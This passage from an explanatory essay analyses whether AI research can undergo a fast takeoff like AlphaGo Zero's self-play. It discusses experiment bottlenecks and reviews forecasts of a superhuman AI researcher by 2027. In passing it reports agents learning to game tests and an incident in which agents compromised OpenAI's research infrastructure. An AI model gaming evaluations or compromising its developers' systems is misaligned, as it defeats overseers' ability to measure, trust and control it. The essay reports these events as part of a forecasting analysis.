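AI research has no exact simulator like the one Go has. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out what a change to the training method does. Small experiments can serve as an approximate simulator, but they sometimes mislead. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning slowed a model's early progress but raised its performance ceiling, so a researcher relying on a short test might have rejected the better method.

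Researchers can reliably measure some kinds of progress, such as whether a program runs faster or how well a model predicts text. It's much harder to tell whether a model has become more useful, honest or original, and agents that see a test may learn to game it. Even the task success rates in OpenAI's September report came from an AI classifier, which left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

AI research is open-ended. A new type of network or source of data can change which methods work, and lessons from the previous generation of models may stop applying.

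The fourth condition, an amplification step that reliably beats the raw model, is at least partly met. Agents can try many approaches, run the code and keep what works. But their success rates on longer tasks are 46% and 35%, so someone or something has to recognise the failures before they enter the next model's training data or code.

AI research offers harder tasks as agents improve, but the tasks may get harder too quickly. Self-play keeps Go games evenly matched, whereas nothing ensures that the next discovery in AI research is within reach of the current agents. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, better agents may only keep progress at the same pace.

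AI research therefore meets the conditions much less fully than Go does. This makes it less likely that progress in AI research will be as smooth as it was in Go, but it doesn't rule out a fast takeoff by another route. People do research without an exact simulator or a perfect score, and agents don't need AlphaGo Zero's training cycle to contribute.

### Experiments that take days

AlphaGo Zero could play a game against itself in less than two minutes. R1-Zero's 198-hour training run included hundreds of rounds in which the model learned from its own answers, but the whole run was one experiment for someone trying to improve the training method. A company could finish only four such experiments in a row in 40 days.

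An AI system doing research could run many experiments at once if it had enough chips. But parallel experiments can't build on each other's results, and each one takes computing power from the others. An experiment's result may also be ambiguous, unlike the result of a Go game, in which case researchers have to repeat the experiment or analyse the result for days.

Suppose one step of research takes ten days. People spend five on design, coding and analysis, and computers spend the other five running the experiment. If agents do the people's share ten times as fast, the step takes 5.5 days, and progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the speed of progress, because the experiment would still take five days.

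The calculation assumes that agents run the same experiments as people. Better researchers might choose more informative ones, learn more from small models or stop bad runs early. They might also reduce the computing power needed for training. If a gain like KataGo's were possible for language models, the same chips could run 50 times as many experiments of the same kind. OpenAI says computing power limits research, but it also expects the tasks hardest to automate to become bottlenecks. It has not published figures that show which limit matters more.

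### Forecasts for 2027

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to change its predictions sharply. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely moved. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best researchers in the world.

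They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Together, these forecasts describe a fast takeoff.

From METR's figures, they estimated that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what one gets by taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

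| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much work Claude does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each increase in model ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if software progress alone can sustain a takeoff | 2027 |
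| Their full model, keeping only runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods give fairly similar dates, but they aren't independent. Several rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company, and most assume that a recent trend will continue. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates will change together. The fifth row assumes much of what is in dispute, namely that better software can keep speeding up AI research without more chips.

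The full model is also hard to interpret because its earlier forecast missed by so much. In August, the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which that speed-up happened and looked at what came next. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is basically right, but such a large miss might also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about the cause.

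A twofold speed-up is also not yet a fast takeoff. At twice the old pace, ten years of progress would take five years. If the pace were twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the same progress would take two and a half years. Only a speed-up that grows much faster than this would compress it into months. METR's measurement covers at most the beginning of such a curve, and early gains are a poor guide to where the gains will stop, as in the first rounds of any training cycle.

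The forecasts also depend on people's decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August, it put further restrictions on Astra. In the training runs OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A company can therefore restrict its most advanced model while the rest of its research continues at almost the same scale.
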